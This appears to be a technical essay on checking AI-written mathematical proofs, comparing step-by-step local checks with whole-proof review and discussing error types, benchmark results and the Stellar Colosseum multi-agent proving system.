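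A proof can fail by citing a true lemma where it does not apply. In First Proof's second batch, a submission to a problem about Möbius bands, the one-sided loops made by twisting a strip and joining its ends, relied on a published theorem about how long such a strip must be for its width. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the theorem did not apply because some of the maps in the proof did not preserve distances. Confirming the conditions of every cited result would expose this error, and Sun's agent and the block checks already have that duty. The check can stay local because the theorem's conditions and the facts about the maps fit into one prompt.

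Notation can become inconsistent within an argument. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tests for this by capitalizing a symbol in one equation of a physics paper but leaving it lowercase in the surrounding text. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, describe a more serious mismatch in a model's proof. The proof defines the normal to a curve as pointing to the right of the direction of travel, then uses a curvature formula that assumes it points left, so the curvature has the wrong sign. A local check can compare the two lines because they are in the same step. If they were far apart, the verifier would need an accurate copy of the definition alongside the formula.

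Requiring a proof that the cases are exhaustive exposes the missing x = 0 in x² = 3x, because that trace visibly splits into cases, but the requirement doesn't help when a trace contains no split. In another of Kong and colleagues' examples, the problem covers all x with |x| > M, which includes large negative numbers. The model wrote x > M and never considered the negative numbers, an omission that can be found only by comparing the trace with the problem.

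A circular argument can leave no loop in the graph if a premise restates the conclusion in different words. One model had to prove that a relation was antisymmetric, meaning that two different items cannot each come before the other. It derived this from the absence of cycles, which is an equivalent claim in that setting. A proof can also assume its conclusion by citing it as a known result. On First Proof's metric geometry problem, a submission quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author. The paper contains no such theorem. A conditional check would pass the submission because the conclusion follows from the invented result, but looking up the source would reveal the error. The verifier could also check whether each premise is as strong as the conclusion. Each check compares only two statements, but recognizing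 that they are equivalent can be as hard as the problem itself.

Contradictions between distant steps are difficult to find locally because no arrow connects them. In the biomedical trace that VeriCoT checked, a size limit in one step ruled out the large molecules in a later step. Checking every pair of steps in a 154-step trace would take 11,781 comparisons. A shared store of claims, like SymStep's grid, avoids most of these comparisons, but using one is still a check of the whole trace. In principle, perfect checks of every premise and inference would make a whole-trace check unnecessary.

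#### Does the proof address the problem?

Another submission on the metric geometry problem proved a different, weaker theorem that follows from standard facts. In a formal language, a program can compare the derived statement with the required one, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou count a mismatch as a separate type of error. A model has to make the comparison when the statements are in ordinary language.

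In their tests on FirstProofGradingBench, Barkallah and colleagues added a step before the search for errors, in which a model judges whether the theorem in the proof matches the original problem. The model receives the original problem together with the complete proof for the whole-proof baseline, or with only the theorem block of the rewrite for the block method. If the rewrite corrected the theorem without noting the change, the mismatch would therefore be hidden from the model in the block method.

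Even if the two statements match, the argument may fail to prove the theorem it states. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) lists proofs that show a condition is sufficient but not that it is necessary, and inductions that never establish the step from k to k + 1. A verifier could guard against these gaps by writing down what a complete proof must contain before it reads the proof. Barkallah and colleagues included the initial comparison in both of their methods, so their results do not show how many errors the comparison caught.

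### Scores by type of error

Most tests of verifiers combine all errors into one score. In *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) reported separate scores for different types of error. They had GPT-4o alter correct solutions to math problems, with different instructions for each type, and labeled every step. The table gives the results for four types. Each score reflects how well a person or model labels both faulty and correct steps.

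| | False statement | Contradiction between steps | Missing condition | Circular steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.8 | 85.0 | 81.6 | 81.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.2 | 68.5 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 73.7 | 71.1 | 60.3 | 58.8 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 67.4 | 72.3 | 57.8 | 55.6 |

The three models scored 5 to 13 points lower on missing conditions than on false statements, while people scored only 3 points lower. Contradictions were not consistently harder than false statements. The column for circular steps gives little information about circular support, because PRMBench treats circularity as a kind of redundancy in which the reasoning loops back to an earlier step. The models are old, but work such as *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) still uses the categories.

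Omissions also escape newer systems that read the whole text. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran several frontier models and two commercial review tools on them. The best system caught 71 errors, and the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake.

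Searching harder for omissions can produce false alarms. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge compared AI-written proofs with longer ones from Heath's edition of Euclid. Experts reviewed 29 of the judge's reported errors and confirmed 26. In the other three, the judge had flagged the AI proof for omitting a case about cubes that the longer proof included, but the AI proof was correct without it. A different argument may need different cases, so the verifier has to check the cases against the problem rather than against another proof.

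### Fatal and recoverable errors

AdvancedMathBench, released in July 2026, includes 888 proofs written by models, mostly for undergraduate and doctoral exam problems. Experts read each proof past its first mistake because that mistake is often minor. They marked an error as fatal if it breaks the whole argument, and as recoverable if a small correction or added justification would fix it.

The proof with the wrong normal vector contains both kinds of error. It is meant to show that the circle is the shortest smooth closed curve around a given area. The sign error in step 5 is recoverable because the proof only needs the curvature to be constant, and reversing the sign leaves it constant. The error in step 9 is fatal because the step concludes that the circle is shortest without showing that a shortest curve exists. The proof has shown only that a shortest curve, if there is one, must be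 a circle.

The same reasoning would "prove" that 1 is the largest positive integer. The square of any integer n greater than 1 is larger than n, so only 1 could be the largest. That inference is valid, but there is no largest integer. Requiring an existence proof for every object the argument assumes would expose the gap in both cases.

A verifier that stopped at the first error would reject the proof about the circle because of a harmless sign error. But the benchmark also counts a proof as incorrect if it contains either kind of error, so a verifier loses credit for accepting a proof whose only error is recoverable.

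The table shows how four models did when they read complete proofs. The last column also takes their reasons into account, so a model that rejected a proof but missed its fatal error got only half credit.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejection score, counting reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1 |
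| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that verifiers struggle with errors that require checking the whole argument. Their breakdown of the 112 invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted only partly supports this. In 71 of them, the missed error was an unjustified leap, a false mathematical claim or a miscalculation, which checking one step could often catch. Only 28 involved an incomplete argument, a misread problem or circular reasoning. The paper does not report how often each type occurs in the benchmark, so GPT-5.5 might still miss a larger share of the errors that require checking the whole argument than of the others.

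A verifier can also find a serious omission and give it too little weight. According to *QEDBENCH* (2026), models that grade proofs treat each one as a "bag of valid mathematical statements" and give generous credit despite a fatal gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 0.9 out of 1 to a graph theory proof that omitted the necessary assumption that the graph is connected. Rejecting a proof for any fatal error prevents valid statements from making up for it, but only if the verifier recognizes the error as fatal.

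### Stellar Colosseum

*STELLAR COLOSSEUM* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, September 2026) describes a system that combines local checks with checks of the whole proof. Google Research developed it for problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Many copies of a model, called agents, write a proof in sections and review it along the way.

The agents start by proposing strategies and trying to refute them. Another check then decides whether a strategy is specific enough to divide into sections. The strategy can leave the hardest lemma unproved at this stage, but it must make the lemma's statement and purpose clear. An agent then plans the sections of the proof and lists which earlier sections each may use. These lists form a dependency graph before the proof is written, so the system does not have to extract premises from finished text.

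Agents can write independent sections in parallel. A local reviewer compares each finished section with its assigned task and the sections it relies on, and labels it ready, conditional or rejected. If a defect remains, the system retries that section with the failed version and the objections as input, and keeps completed work elsewhere.

#### The final review

Once all the sections are in place, several reviewers independently read the original problem and the complete proof. They also receive "audit cards" from the local reviews, which list earlier objections and conditional claims, so they can check whether a later section treats a doubtful claim as established. Reviewers are told to read to the end even if they find a fatal gap early, and not to treat a local verdict of "ready" as a proof.

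Lin and colleagues list the errors this reading should catch. A section may use an earlier result under the wrong assumptions, notation or definitions may change partway through, a case may be missing, or the conclusion may not match the problem. When an error involves two sections, the review names the section that supplies the result and the section that misuses it.

The system merges the reviews in stages. In the standard setting, eight agents each combine five of the 16 reviews, drawn at random, and two further rounds reduce the results to one report. The agents remove duplicate objections but keep distinct ones. A single concrete fatal defect is enough to reject the proof, however many reviewers accepted it.

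The random draws weaken this rule slightly. If only one of the 16 reviewers finds the defect, each of the eight agents has an 11 in 16 chance of not receiving that review, so the chance that none of them receives it is (11/16)⁸, or about 5%. Giving every agent a complete list of the alleged fatal defects would prevent this.

After a rejection, the system revises the affected sections or the outline, and the reviewers read the whole proof again. If the central strategy has failed, the agents go back to looking for a new one.

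#### Results

Lin and colleagues tested the system on TCS-Bench, which has 300 theorems from recent papers in theoretical computer science. An automatic grader with access to a reference proof scored the answers.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Pro alone | 68.0% |
| Stellar Colosseum with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% |
| Stellar Colosseum with Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.0% |
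| Choice between the two Colosseum proofs | 71.0% |
| Perfect choice between them | 77.3% |

The system improved Gemini 3.1 Pro's result by almost 24 percentage points, but it also used far more computation, and the paper reports no comparison in which both use the same amount. The paper also does not test the system without its final review of the whole proof, so the gain could come from better strategies, local retries or that review.

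The choice between the two proofs gives some indirect evidence about the final review. For the 71.0% result, Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote eight critiques of the Gemini 3.1 Pro proof. The system submitted that proof if at least five of them rated it correct, and the other proof if not. When the system relied on its own Gemini 3.1 Pro verifier instead, the result was 64.7%. A perfect choice would have solved 38 more problems than the internal verifier's choices and 19 more than the choices based on the outside critiques. Reading the whole proof evidently does not guarantee a correct verdict, and a different model may find errors that the first one missed.

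A finished solution to a programming problem is easier to check because a computer can run it. The system solved 213 of 222 Codeforces problems without running its programs and 218 when it could compile and run them on test inputs. The dependency graph published for one of these problems is a chain, so its parts could not be solved in parallel.

The system also contributed to five new research results and produced proof drafts of 46 and 75 pages for a problem of Donald Knuth's about directed cycles. Lin and colleagues do not report how many proofs passed every local review and then failed the final one, so these results do not show how often the final review catches what the local reviews miss.

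### Does someone still have to read the whole proof?

One position is that global errors become local once the proof states its premises and the verifier makes the right checks. The induction over the dependency graph supports this, since a proof that meets all five of the induction's conditions cannot have a false conclusion. Each fault then corresponds to a specific question to check: whether the cases cover the whole range, whether a theorem's conditions hold, or whether the last line answers the problem. *ProofGap* (2026) shows how a program can produce some of these questions from a written solution by generating local tasks that list the assumptions available at a given point and the goal to prove.

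Sun argues that whole-proof readings suffer from "context poisoning", in which plausible text around a flaw makes the flaw look acceptable. Hiding most of that text during a check reduces its influence.

The opposing position is that a list of duties can itself be incomplete. If a model derives the list from the proof, it may leave out whatever the proof leaves out. Deriving it from the problem helps with missing cases and unused constraints, which are both real risks. *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* (2026) has separate error categories for missed edge cases, omitted constraints and reasoning about a narrower problem. But the verifier cannot learn from the problem alone which definitions will change meaning during the proof, or which objects the proof will use without showing that they exist.

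The two positions differ less in practice than they seem to. Barkallah and colleagues' rewriter reads the complete proof before splitting it, as does any model that extracts a dependency graph. The remaining dispute is whether a model that has read everything should also judge the result. Barkallah and colleagues' block checks beat an ordinary whole-proof reading only when a final reviewer compared the block reports with the original proof, and OSVERIFY's validator had a similar effect. These are the most direct comparisons of local, whole and combined checks, and they favor the combination. However, neither comparison separates results by type of error, so the final reviewer may mainly have removed false alarms about single steps rather than found global errors.

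### What a decisive experiment would measure

A decisive test would start with copies of long proofs that experts have approved. It would leave some copies unchanged and introduce one global fault into each of the others, covering all six types. If the fault is a missing case, any sentence that gives the number of cases would also need to change. Because planted faults can differ from natural ones, the test should also include flawed proofs by current models, with expert labels for the type of each error.

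The same model would then check every proof in four ways: a reading of the whole proof, ordinary local checks, local checks with the added duties, and the last of these followed by a whole-proof reading. Each method would get the same amount of computation, so the whole-proof method could read each proof several times. The researchers would set all the methods to reject the same share of sound proofs and compare how many faults of each type they caught.

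The most informative group would be the faulty proofs that pass every local check even with the added duties. If there are hardly any, the duties are enough for these types of error. If there are many and the final reading catches a good share of them, someone has to read the whole proof. If there were 60 such proofs and the final reading caught none, the true rate at which it catches them would very probably be below 5%.

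Stellar Colosseum already produces much of the necessary data. Each run records the local verdicts, the assembled proof and the final objections, so experts could examine the proofs that the final review rejected after the local reviewer had marked every section ready. They would need to judge whether each objection was right, and whether the fault lay in one section that the local reviewer should have rejected or only in how the sections fit together.
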